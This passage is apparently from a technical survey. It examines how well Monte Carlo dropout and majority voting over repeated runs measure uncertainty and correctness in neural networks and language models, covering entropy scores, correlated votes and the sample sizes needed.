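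| Observations | Exact posterior, standard deviation | Dropout at p = 0.1, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The exact uncertainty shrinks almost to zero, while the dropout spread doubles. The spread grows because the formula for λ weakens the weight decay as data accumulate, which lets m rise from 1 to 2. With 10,000 observations, the weight is still about 2 in 90% of runs and 0 in the other 10%.

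A real network can have many units that carry the same signal. If 100 units did so in this example, each contributing equally, the spread would settle at about 0.07 and would not fall to zero with more data. Its final size would depend on how many units duplicate one another, so a narrow spread may mean that the network computes the answer redundantly.

Osband and colleagues call their own result "somewhat contrived", and it is narrower than it may seem. It concerns copies of the entire data set. If one fact becomes more common in the training data while the rest stays the same, its share of the average loss rises, and training works harder to get it right under every mask. The loss for linear models in *Deep Insights* shows how. It contains the term

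p(1 − p) Σᵢ mᵢ² Σₙ xₙᵢ²

where mᵢ is the i-th stored weight and xₙᵢ is the i-th input of example n. This is the total variance across masks on the training inputs, so training pushes the spread down there and has no direct reason to do so elsewhere. Masked networks can therefore disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones even at a fixed rate. They can give a useful ranking of inputs while the size of the spread is wrong.

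An uncertainty estimate of the wrong size does matter for an agent that learns by trial and error, because the agent should stop experimenting once it knows enough. Gal and Ghahramani tested dropout on an agent that collected rewards in a simple simulated world. At each step, the agent drew one mask and took the action that looked best under it. Its average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for an agent that explored by sometimes acting at random. But the dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which Gal and Ghahramani attributed to the random moves it was still making. This would be expected if the variation between masks does not shrink as the agent gains experience.

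### Letting the data set the rate

The most direct reply to Osband's objection is to learn the dropout rate during training. *Deep Insights* derives the necessary addition to the loss, −(K/N)H(p), where K is the number of inputs to the layer and

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H is largest at p = 0.5, so this term pulls the rate towards one half. Its effect is stronger in wide layers and weaker when there are more data. The training error usually pulls the other way, since masks make it harder to fit the data. In the linear case, the best rate falls to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity, and so does the spread.

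*Concrete Dropout* makes this practical. Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, but standard dropout switches each unit fully on or off. The method instead multiplies each unit by a random number between 0 and 1, usually very close to either end, and learns the dropout rate together with the weights. The paper reports better-calibrated uncertainty in large models, without the need to train a separate network for each candidate rate.

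Learning the dropout rate lets the spread shrink as data arrive, but the spread can still be wrong. In the one-weight example, the best rate after one observation is 0.27, which gives a standard deviation of 0.44, compared with 0.71 for the exact posterior. After ten observations, the best rate is about one in 80 million and the standard deviation is 0.0002, when it should be 0.30. The spread collapses because dropout allows the weight only two values, one of which is zero, and ten observations are enough to rule out zero. Large networks have more ways to vary, so this example exaggerates the problem, but Osband and colleagues note that Concrete Dropout comes with no guarantee on how far it is from exact inference.

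*Deep Insights* reports mixed results from choosing the dropout rate by the variational objective. In networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, the objective and the predictive log-likelihood on new data agreed on which rates were good when τ was 20 or 50. When τ was 10, p = 0.5 scored better than no dropout on the objective but worse on new data. The two measures agreed again with a thousand times as many data points, which suggests that the term in H(p) had outweighed the evidence with the smaller dataset.

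In the standard procedure, the user chooses a fixed dropout rate, according to the tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023). In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), for example, astronomers searched over a grid of settings, found that accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and chose 12.5% because it gave the most accurate classifications. That is a sensible way to choose a classifier, but the rate also sets the size of the uncertainty, and choosing the rate for accuracy does not ensure that this size is correct.

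### What a set of masks cannot express

Some patterns of uncertainty are out of reach at any dropout rate. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single number x as its input. Under random masks on the hidden units, the variance of its output is

Var f(x) = c Σᵢ vᵢ² max(0, aᵢx + bᵢ)²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the incoming weight and bias of unit i, vᵢ is its outgoing weight, and c depends only on p. Each term in the sum is flat at zero on one side and curves upwards on the other, so the total is bowl-shaped and can't have a hump in the middle. Suppose the training data lie in two clusters, around x = −1 and x = 1, and the standard deviation is 0.1 at both. At x = 0, where there are no data at all, it can be at most 0.1. An exact posterior would normally be wider in the gap. Approximations that give every weight its own independent bell curve have a similar limitation. The bowl-shape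 argument does not carry over to deeper networks, which can produce more complicated variance curves, but it does show that the family can fail on a very simple problem.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the whole family of dropout approximations. With two weights, the approximation consists of four points: both weights at their stored values, either one at zero, or both at zero. With ten weights, there are 1,024 points. They fitted a ten-weight model to noisy data from a known curve, a problem for which the exact posterior can be calculated. That posterior had a single smooth peak. None of the dropout approximation's points was at the true weights, so it gave the true model a probability of zero, and its divergence from the posterior was infinite. Approximations built from bell curves had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2.

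The zero probability is not a strong objection, because any finite collection of networks would fail that test, even exact samples from the posterior. The position of the spikes is a better reason for doubt. Once training has set the stored weights, the other 1,023 points are fixed, because each is the same set of weights with some of them changed to zero. The data affect those points only through the stored weights. Le Folgoc and colleagues call the many peaks "a design artefact".

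They suggest that dropout roughly approximates a different Bayesian model, whose prior assumes that many weights are zero. Training fits the stored weights, but the masks are drawn from the prior and never updated on data. *Deep Insights* works out a better approximation for a closely related prior. Draws from that approximation also set some groups of weights to zero, but the chance of zeroing a group depends on how large its fitted weights are. Ordinary dropout uses one rate for all groups, so it is as likely to drop a unit that the data strongly support as one that hardly matters.

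Variational Gaussian dropout, another variant, has a separate flaw. It multiplies the weights by Gaussian noise instead of switching them off, and its prior gives equal mass to every order of magnitude, so the prior's total mass is infinite. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) shows that the posterior's total is generally infinite too, because the prior puts infinite mass near zero and data rarely rule out a weight of zero. The method then has no proper posterior to approximate. This objection does not apply to on-off masks with a Gaussian prior, though the similar names make the two methods easy to confuse.

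### Dropout as an ensemble

Dropout can be useful even if the masked networks are not posterior samples. Its inventors interpreted it as averaging over an ensemble of many networks, and Labach and colleagues found in 2019 that neither this interpretation nor the Bayesian one had come to dominate research. Under the ensemble interpretation, the masked networks are a set of related models, and their disagreement is a useful measure of uncertainty if it predicts errors in practice.

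Disagreement among masked runs is sometimes useful, for example in active learning, where a program picks the examples that a person should label next. In image classification, choosing the images on which the runs disagree can improve a network significantly, according to the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021). This method needs only a ranking of the images, so it works even when the size of the disagreement means little.

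If masked networks were exact posterior samples, the share that chose an answer would estimate that answer's probability under the model. If they are treated only as an ensemble, that interpretation no longer holds, and agreement is just a score that needs calibrating against known answers.

Monte Carlo dropout can also be compared with deep ensembles, which are networks trained separately from different random starts. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) introduced them as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. According to the literature review in *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), deep ensembles were at least as well calibrated as approximate Bayesian networks and clearly beat Monte Carlo dropout on inputs unlike the training data. The review also cites Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022), who compared deep ensembles, dropout, DropConnect and a fourth method, and found that ensembles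 were best at separating model uncertainty from data uncertainty. These comparisons involved image classifiers and other networks much smaller than current language models.

A plausible reason for the difference is that masked networks overlap heavily. At p = 0.1, two masked networks on average both keep 81% of the units, with identical weights, and both drop 1%, so they differ in only 18%. If training led to a mistaken rule that many units support, most masked networks will apply it. Separately trained networks share no weights and can reach quite different solutions that fit the training data equally well, so they can disagree more on new inputs. Neither method can do much about errors in the training data, since every network learns from the same examples.

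Several researchers have tried to make masked networks differ more from one another. Ray and Srivastava describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2019), who blamed the poor calibration of Monte Carlo dropout on too little diversity and masked whole blocks, channels or layers instead of single units. Pop and Fulop (2018) trained several dropout networks from different starts and combined the masked runs of all of them. That gives up part of dropout's main advantage, which is that it needs only one training run and one set of weights, while a deep ensemble of five networks needs five of each. Both need several passes to answer a question.

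Recent results are less one-sided. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) compared dropout, DropConnect, deep ensembles and other methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A separate network first compressed each image, and each method was then tested on ten yes-or-no questions, one per class. Dropout and DropConnect scored better than the other methods on a new measure that Hoarau calls epistemic calibration. It groups inputs on which the networks give similar predictions, and checks whether the variance among the networks matches their average squared distance from the observed frequency of "yes" in that group.

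The name suggests a test of model uncertainty, but a little algebra shows that the measure mostly tests something else. If h is the prediction of one network and h̄ is the average over all of them, then

average of (f − h)² = (f − h̄)² + variance of h

In a narrow group, the variance on the right cancels against the reported variance, leaving (f − h̄)², the squared error of the average prediction. Identical networks, which never disagree, would get a perfect score if their shared prediction were well calibrated. Hoarau proves a related result, that under perfect epistemic calibration the spread contains no information about the right answer that the average lacks. Dropout's good result is therefore evidence that its average predictions were reliable on a fairly simple task, but not that masks disagree where the network lacks knowledge.

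A single network can also be well calibrated on average. Ray and Srivastava compared their own method with ten others, including Monte Carlo dropout, on CIFAR-10 and repeated each test with three random seeds. Their method uses one network in a single pass, compares each image with a learned prototype for every class, then rescales its confidence with a fitted temperature. Its expected calibration error was 0.010, while those of the other ten ranged from 0.044 to 0.102.

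## What does vote agreement measure?

Vote agreement is the share of runs that give the majority answer. If V(a) is the number of votes for answer a in K runs, then

agreement = maxₐ V(a) / K

Vote agreement is the share of votes that go to the most common answer, and statisticians call 1 minus this share the variation ratio. Eight votes for A and two for B give an agreement of 0.8 and a variation ratio of 0.2. Eight votes for A, one for B and one for C give the same scores, because both depend only on the top answer's share.

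Vote entropy uses all the counts:

vote entropy = −Σₐ (V(a)/K) ln (V(a)/K)

Vote entropy is zero when every run gives the same answer and highest when every run gives a different one. With natural logarithms, an 8–2 split gives 0.500 nats and an 8–1–1 split gives 0.639 nats. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of runs or the number of possible answers, whichever is smaller, so that it ranges from 0 to 1.

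Entropy estimated from a few votes is usually too low, because rare answers often get no votes. With r possible answers, the shortfall is about (r − 1)/(2K) nats when K is large, as *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) explains. The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back, using the number of different answers seen in place of r, because r is often unknown. It raises the entropy of the 8–2 split to 0.550 nats and that of the 8–1–1 split to 0.739 nats. It adds nothing to a unanimous vote, because only one answer has appeared, although a missed second answer would matter most there.

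*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) used the corrected entropy to improve the vote. The study sampled 128 answers per question from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. In a plain vote among groups, a group split 5–3 counts as much as a unanimous one. The new method let a group keep more of its vote when its entropy was low, and passed the rest to groups with similar reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 42.2%.

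### Scores that use probabilities

A vote records only which answer came out under each mask. A classifier also gives a probability for every answer, as does a language model choosing among lettered options, and two common scores use those probabilities. Let pₖ(a) be the probability of answer a under mask k, and p̄(a) its average over the K masks. Then

predictive entropy = −Σₐ p̄(a) ln p̄(a)

mutual information = predictive entropy − average over k of [−Σₐ pₖ(a) ln pₖ(a)]

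The part in square brackets is the entropy of a single masked network. Mutual information is therefore high when the average prediction is uncertain but the individual networks are confident, which can happen only if they are confident of different answers. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) proposed using mutual information to choose which examples to label, and called it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). In the Bayesian reading of dropout, predictive entropy is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the single networks is the data uncertainty, and mutual information is the model uncertainty.

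Four cases with two possible answers show what the vote leaves out. Each network votes for the answer it finds more likely, and entropies are in nats:

| Probability of A | Agreement | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 under every mask | 100% | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.51 under every mask | 100% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 under half, 0.01 under half | 50% | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| 0.51 under half, 0.49 under half | 50% | 0.693 | 0.0002 |

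A model whose dropout networks all barely prefer A gets the same perfect agreement as one whose networks are all almost certain of A. The vote can also exaggerate disagreement. If one network gives A a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, their predictions are nearly identical, but their votes split just as they would if the networks were almost certain of opposite answers.

*Committee-Based Sample Selection* argues for discarding the models' probabilities and counting only their votes. In its example, a machine flips coins of different colours, and four models estimate each colour's chance of heads from past flips. For red coins, the estimates are 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. Any single flip is very uncertain, but all four models predict heads, so more data on red coins would probably not change the prediction. For blue coins, the estimates are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55, so the vote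 splits evenly, and more flips could settle which side to pick. The vote is therefore useful for deciding which coins to study. But a user who wants to know how likely an answer is to be right needs the probability, as someone betting on the next flip would.

Under a fixed mask, a greedy network gives the same answer every time, so the entropy of its output is zero, and the mutual information between answer and mask equals the vote entropy. The zero comes from the decoding rule, which picks A every time even if the network gives A a probability of 0.51 and B 0.49. The vote entropy is therefore not a measure of model uncertainty alone. If each run instead samples its answer from pₖ, the vote shares approach p̄ as K grows, and the vote entropy approaches the predictive entropy. If A has a probability of 0.51 under every mask, agreement is then about 51%.

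Papers use the names of these scores inconsistently. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, define the variation ratio as 1 − maxₐ p̄(a), using averaged probabilities instead of vote shares. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) calls the same formula "sampled maximum probability". For the network in the table above that barely prefers A, this formula would give 0.49, while the vote-count version gives 0. *Active Learning Over Multiple Domains in Natural Language Tasks* (2022) warns that Siddhant and Lipton's version of BALD is closer to the variation ratio than to mutual information.

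Gal and colleagues compared the scores on handwritten digits. They trained a network with dropout on 20 labelled images, ran it with masks on over the unlabelled ones, added the ten images with the highest score together with their labels, and trained again. They did this 100 times for each score. The table gives the number of added images needed to reach each error rate, averaged over three repetitions:

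| Score used to choose images | 10% error | 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio | 120 | 295 |
| Mutual information (BALD) | 145 | 335 |
| Predictive entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Average standard deviation of the probabilities | 230 | 695 |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 |

Three repetitions are too few to rank the top three scores firmly, but all three needed less than half as many images as random choice to reach 5%. The cruder scores may have done as well as mutual information because handwritten digits rarely have two defensible labels, which leaves little data uncertainty to remove. *Active Learning Over Multiple Domains* reports that the variation ratio was less suitable than BALD on photographs of skin lesions.

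### Distance from a decision boundary

Agreement estimates the chance that a random mask, at the chosen rate and in the chosen layers, produces the majority answer. If the unmasked network gives that answer too, this is the chance that a mask leaves the answer unchanged. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, define the corresponding quantity for a language model with random offsets of size σ added to its logits:

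q_σ(a | x) = probability that a random offset leads to answer a on input x

With more runs, the majority vote settles on the answer with the highest q, and agreement approaches that answer's q, which depends on the noise size. With greedy decoding at σ = 0, or with masks at p = 0, every run gives the same answer, so agreement is 100% on every question, however hard.

The link to distance is exact in one simple case. Suppose a classifier separates A from B with a straight boundary, and a tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an input that lies a distance d from it. The input stays on its own side with probability

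agreement = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. An agreement of 84% puts the input one σ from the boundary, and 97.7% puts it two σ away. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned the formula round and proved that it gives a guarantee for classifiers of any shape. If more than half of the noisy copies of an input get the same answer, the majority answer stays the same for every change to the input smaller than σΦ⁻¹(agreement). The guarantee concerns stability only, so a wrong answer far from the boundary also gets a large safe distance.

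Masks disturb the network instead of the input, and their effects need not follow a bell curve. A similar formula still works roughly if the mask sits just before the final layer and many units each make a small contribution cᵢ to A's lead. The standard deviation of the lead across masks is then

s = √(p/(1 − p)) × √(Σ cᵢ²)

and agreement is about Φ(lead/s). The average lead does not change with p, because of the division by 1 − p, but the noise does. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 triples s. A question with 97.7% agreement at p = 0.1 would have 99.8% at p = 0.05, 91% at p = 0.2 and 75% at p = 0.5, with the same weights and the same input.

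Deeper masks have more complicated effects, but they too can change the next token only by changing the logits. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) proved that the top answer can change only if its lead over the runner-up is at most √2 times the size of the shift in the logits (the square root of the summed squared changes). Overcoming a 3-point lead takes a shift of at least 2.12, which is just enough if the leader loses 1.5 points and the runner-up gains 1.5.

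One unmasked pass already gives the lead. Extra runs can add information only if the size of the shift differs between inputs with the same lead and that difference is related to whether the answer is correct. The size did differ for the two toy networks with a lead of 0.8. Kalita and Singh tested this for image classifiers by mildly changing the pictures, for example with small rotations. Among clean images with similar leads, the size of the shift predicted errors with an AUROC of only 51.5%, so agreement there mostly measured the lead, using more compute than a single pass. Masks could behave differently because they disturb the network's own features.

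A written answer involves many token choices, and the top token's lead over the runner-up can differ at each one. If an answer depended on 20 independent token choices, and each stayed the same in 98% of runs with dropout, all 20 would stay the same in 67% of runs. Agreement on the final answer can be higher, because different wording may lead to the same result. A long solution still offers more chances for a mask to change the answer than a one-word reply does, so the same level of agreement can mean different things for the two.

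### Changing the rate at inference

Nothing in the software forces a user to keep the dropout rate from training. Luna, Luna and Figueiredo, in *Characterizing Monte Carlo Dropout to Quantify Uncertainty in Trained Neural Networks*, trained one network at p = 0.5 to predict Californian house values, then ran it at rates from 0.1 to 0.9 without retraining. The predictions are amounts of money, so there are no votes to count. But their figures for a single house show what would happen to a vote on whether it is worth more than $150,000. The last column below assumes that the predictions follow a bell curve:

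| Rate at inference | Average prediction | Standard deviation | Runs above $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $111,000 | $9,550 | practically 0% |
| 0.2 | $122,000 | $14,400 | 3% |
| 0.5 | $158,000 | $33,300 | 59% |
| 0.7 | $186,000 | $61,700 | 72% |
| 0.8 | $214,000 | $120,000 | 70% |

The house was worth $178,000. At a dropout rate of p = 0.1, the vote would be nearly unanimous and wrong, while at p = 0.5 a narrow majority would be right. Raising the dropout rate changes the average as well as the spread, so agreement can fall until the majority answer changes and then rise again.

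Across the 3,000 test examples, the average prediction was most accurate at dropout rates of about 0.4 to 0.6, close to the rate used in training. Above 0.6 the error grew and eventually exceeded that of the unmasked network. Luna and colleagues also list 95% intervals for four houses. None contained the true value at p = 0.1, two did at p = 0.5, and all four did at p = 0.8, but three of the intervals at p = 0.8 were so wide that they included negative prices. These results come from one network on one data set, and the best rate will differ elsewhere.

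Choosing a dropout rate is harder for a network that was trained without dropout. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, added dropout to such networks and argue that only a narrow range of rates is useful. Below that range the predictions barely vary, and above it the errors grow quickly. Ledda et al. therefore pick a low rate and multiply the variance by a constant, the average ratio of squared error to variance on held-out data. This works for numerical predictions because their small variations still differ between inputs. Rescaling doesn't help with votes if every question gets ten out of ten, because the scores remain identical.

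### How many runs are enough?

K runs give only an estimate of the true agreement, meaning the share that would emerge from endless runs with the same settings. If the true agreement is a, the share of votes for that answer has a standard error of

√(a(1 − a)/K)

When the true agreement is a = 0.8, the standard error of the measured agreement is 0.126 for K = 10 runs and 0.04 for K = 100. With ten runs, two questions with the same true agreement can easily score 0.7 and 0.9.

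A unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it appears. If the true agreement is a, all K runs match with probability aᴷ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a gives the lowest true agreement that the vote leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

| Unanimous runs | Lower bound on true agreement |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

Researchers use far more runs when a guarantee depends on the bound. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023). That many runs would take too much computation for long written answers.

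Votes with few runs also overstate agreement on close questions, because agreement is measured for whichever answer happens to be ahead. When two answers are equally likely, agreement averages 0.69 with five runs, 0.62 with ten and 0.54 with a hundred. Agreement scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

Some researchers choose the K at which average uncertainty stops changing. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumour diagnosis, uses this criterion with 10 to 100 runs. An average over many patients stops changing at a much smaller K than any one patient's score, so researchers who use this criterion can choose a K that is too small for decisions about individuals.

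### Stopping early

A fixed K wastes runs on easy questions. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, keep sampling only until the winner is clear:

1. Generate an answer and add it to the count.
2. Estimate the probability P that the current leader is the true most common answer. The calculation draws many possible sets of true vote shares that fit the counts, with a small allowance for answers that have not appeared yet, and checks how often the leader wins.
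3. Compute the Bayes factor, a measure of the strength of the evidence, as s × P/(1 − P), where s is the number of different answers so far.
4. Stop if the Bayes factor reaches a preset threshold or the budget runs out. Otherwise, return to step 1.

They tested the rule on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with 500 competition maths problems. With an average of three samples per problem, the rule matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and with an average of about ten it matched a fixed hundred. Computation fell by less than the number of samples, because the rule stops early mainly on easy problems, which also have shorter answers. The votes came from ordinary token sampling, but the rule also works for masked runs if each run draws a new mask independently.

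The stopping rule identifies the most common answer but doesn't measure the size of its majority. After three matching answers, the observed agreement is 100%, but at 95% confidence the true figure could be as low as 37%. Because sampling stops as soon as one answer pulls ahead, it also tends to stop when that answer's lead is larger than usual. Using agreement as a confidence score therefore requires a fixed number of samples, K, or a correction for the stopping rule.

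An answer can be far ahead of every rival and still have a small share of the votes. *CITE* (2026) describes language-model tasks in which the most common answer has only 20–30% of the probability and thousands of others share the rest. An earlier stopping rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, could not confirm such an answer as the winner, because it also requires the leader to beat the minor answers combined. CITE only requires the leader to beat each rival separately. An agreement of 0.25 can therefore mean a clear winner among thousands of answers or a four-way tie, and vote entropy is one way to tell them apart.

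### Counting answers in free text

All these scores need a rule for when two answers are the same, and exact matching fails for whole sentences. If five runs give "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris", "That would be Paris" and "Lyon", exact matching counts five different answers, so agreement is 20%. Grouping the answers by meaning gives 80%.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the standard way to do this. It samples several answers, puts two in the same group if each entails the other, and computes the entropy over groups:

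semantic entropy = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the total probability of the sampled texts in group c. A second language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, groups the texts. It puts two texts in the same group only if each follows from the other. "In July 1969" entails "in 1969", but the reverse does not hold, so the two answers count as different even though they are compatible. Whether they should count as different depends on what the user asked.

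A simpler version of semantic entropy uses counts instead of probabilities, which makes it vote entropy over meanings. Sakai and colleagues point out that for multiple-choice questions, the groups are just the option letters. This version also has the small-sample problem described above. Studies typically use only about ten answers per question, according to *SENECA* (2026). *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirmed that entropies computed from counts are too low in practice. It corrects for this by estimating the total number of meanings, including those that no run has produced yet.

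*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) avoids the second language model by turning each answer into a vector, called an embedding, and grouping answers whose vectors lie close together. But answers to the same question share most of their content, so their vectors can be close even when the answers differ. When Sakai and colleagues embedded the reasoning behind different answers to the same question, the cosine similarities between groups were all between 0.88 and 0.99. After they subtracted the average vector for the question, the similarities ranged from −0.68 to 0.64. A fixed distance threshold could easily group "1912" with "1913", and one such error can turn a split vote into a unanimous one.

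Grouping answers by meaning does not separate model uncertainty from data uncertainty. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy for one fixed network captures only data uncertainty. Estimating model uncertainty requires averaging over many plausible networks, which dropout masks could supply. One would sample several answers under each mask, compute the semantic entropy of all the answers together, and subtract the average entropy within a mask. Ten masks with ten answers each would require 100 answers per question, and each within-mask entropy would still be estimated from only ten answers.

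## When does agreement show that an answer is correct?

A large majority is good evidence for an answer only if the single votes are right often enough and the voters don't all make the same mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the simplest case in 1785. An odd number K of voters choose between two answers, and each voter is right with probability p, independently of the rest. The majority is then right with probability

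P(majority right) = Σ (over j > K/2) C(K, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to pick j voters out of K. Eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time give a right majority 75% of the time, and 101 such voters do so 98% of the time. Below one half, voting does harm. Eleven voters who are each right 40% of the time give a right majority only 25% of the time, and adding voters lowers the figure further.

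The size of the majority also matters. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and p is the same for every question, the odds that an answer leading by d votes is right are (p/(1 − p))ᵈ to 1. With ten voters at p = 0.6, the leading answer has a 69% chance of being right after a 6–4 split, 92% after an 8–2 split and 98% after a unanimous vote. At p = 0.4, an answer with eight of the ten votes has only an 8% chance. So even for ideal voters, an agreement of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of being right.

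### Why fifty masks are not fifty voters

Masked copies of one model learned from the same data and share nearly all their weights, so when one copy gets a question wrong, the others probably do too. The usual way to express this is an effective number of votes. If r is the correlation between two votes and v is the variance of one vote, the average of K votes has a variance of v[1 + (K − 1)r]/K. The average of n independent votes has a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives

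effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

When the correlation between votes is r = 0.5, 50 votes are equivalent to 1.96 independent ones. This number can't exceed 1/r, which is 2 here, so even a thousand votes would count as only about two.

Measuring r takes questions with known answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, estimate it as

r = (share of pairs of runs that are both right − p²) / (p(1 − p))

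where p is the average accuracy of a single run. One has to score the votes as right or wrong first. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) deals with models that repeatedly accept or reject a response, and computes the correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses. Otherwise a model that accepts every good response and rejects every bad one would seem to have highly correlated votes, when it is merely accurate.

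Votes are correlated across questions even though each run draws its own mask. On any one question, the runs are independent draws with the same chance q of being right, but q is high on some questions and low on others. Yu and colleagues explain this for sampled tokens, and it holds equally for masks.

Suppose a masked model has q = 0.8 on three quarters of the questions and q = 0 on the rest. A single run is right 60% of the time. Two runs are both right on 48% of questions, so r = (0.48 − 0.36)/0.24 = 0.5. A vote among 50 runs gets almost all of the first group right and none of the second, for an accuracy of 75%. Raising the number of runs to 5,000 would make the estimate of agreement on each question much more precise but would not correct any answers in the second group. If the runs in the second group all give the same wrong answer, agreement is higher on the questions the model gets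 wrong (1.0) than on those it gets right (about 0.8).

*Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that factors the voters share make each of them less than 50% likely to be correct. In the example, that chance is 25%. If the shared factors never make the voters this unreliable, the majority still converges on the correct answer, and correlation only slows the convergence.

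The effective number of votes is a poor guide to the accuracy of the majority. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation based on it:

P(majority right) ≈ Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p) / effective votes))

For the example this comes to 61%, well below the true 75%. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) explains that the two can differ because the effective number describes how much the average vote varies, while accuracy depends on how often more than half of the votes are correct. If voters all copy one shared vote half of the time and vote independently otherwise, their correlation is also 0.5, but when each is right 60% of the time, the majority vote of a large group is right 80% of the time.

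### How correlated are real votes?

Most measurements of the correlation between votes come from sampled tokens or different models rather than from dropout masks. Yu and colleagues sampled 32 lines of reasoning per question on GSM8K from models of three families. The effective number of votes reached 96–98% of its ceiling, which implies a correlation of very roughly 0.4 to 0.7 and about two effective votes. Varying the wording of the prompt lowered the correlation in 55 of 60 model-benchmark pairs, by 16% on average. A drop of that size, from 0.5 to 0.42, would raise the ceiling from 2 votes to 2.4.

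*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies trading signals from language models, found a correlation of 0.96 among the votes from three separate calls, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, whereas independent calls of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

Different models also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Every model ran at temperature 0, so disagreement came from differences between the models. On 1,000 sentence pairs, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, the average correlation between errors was 0.391, and the nine votes were worth only 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Unanimous answers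 were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent voters of the same quality. Some of the remaining errors are debatable, because Kohli chose many pairs on which people disagree.

Masked copies of one network have far more in common than models from different companies, so there is little reason to expect their agreement to be better evidence that an answer is correct. A high dropout rate can lower the correlation between their errors, but partly by adding random mistakes to every vote. This is consistent with the earlier result that a majority vote over the COCONUT model's masked runs was no more accurate than a single unmasked run.

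### When there are more than two answers

With open questions, an answer can win without getting half of the votes, so Condorcet's dividing line moves. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, describe each question by two numbers. Bewilderment, η, is the chance that a run gives one of many scattered wrong answers. Deceptiveness, δ, is the chance that a run which avoids those gives the most tempting wrong answer instead of the right one. The probabilities are

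right answer: (1 − η)(1 − δ)

tempting wrong answer: (1 − η)δ

scattered wrong answers: η

They proved that with enough voters, the most common answer is always right if δ is below one half and always wrong if δ is above it, whatever the value of η. If η = 0.8 and δ = 0.4, 12% of runs give the right answer, 8% give the tempting answer, and the other 80% are scattered, so the vote is eventually right. If η = 0 and δ = 0.6, 40% of runs give the right answer and 60% give the tempting one, so the vote is eventually wrong.

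Requiring high agreement filters out the bewildering questions but keeps the very deceptive ones. At η = 0 and δ = 0.95, about 95% of runs give the same wrong answer.

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) proved in *Best-of-Majority* that on some problems the expected error of majority voting stays above a fixed level however many samples one draws. They construct a problem in which wrong answers are more likely than the right one, so extra samples make a wrong answer more certain to win. For an unweighted vote that returns one answer, such a problem exists whenever the right answer has a probability of one third or less. Weighting each vote by a perfect score of the answer's quality does not prevent this failure if the right answer is rare enough. This is a worst-case result, so it shows that voting can fail in this way but not how often it does.

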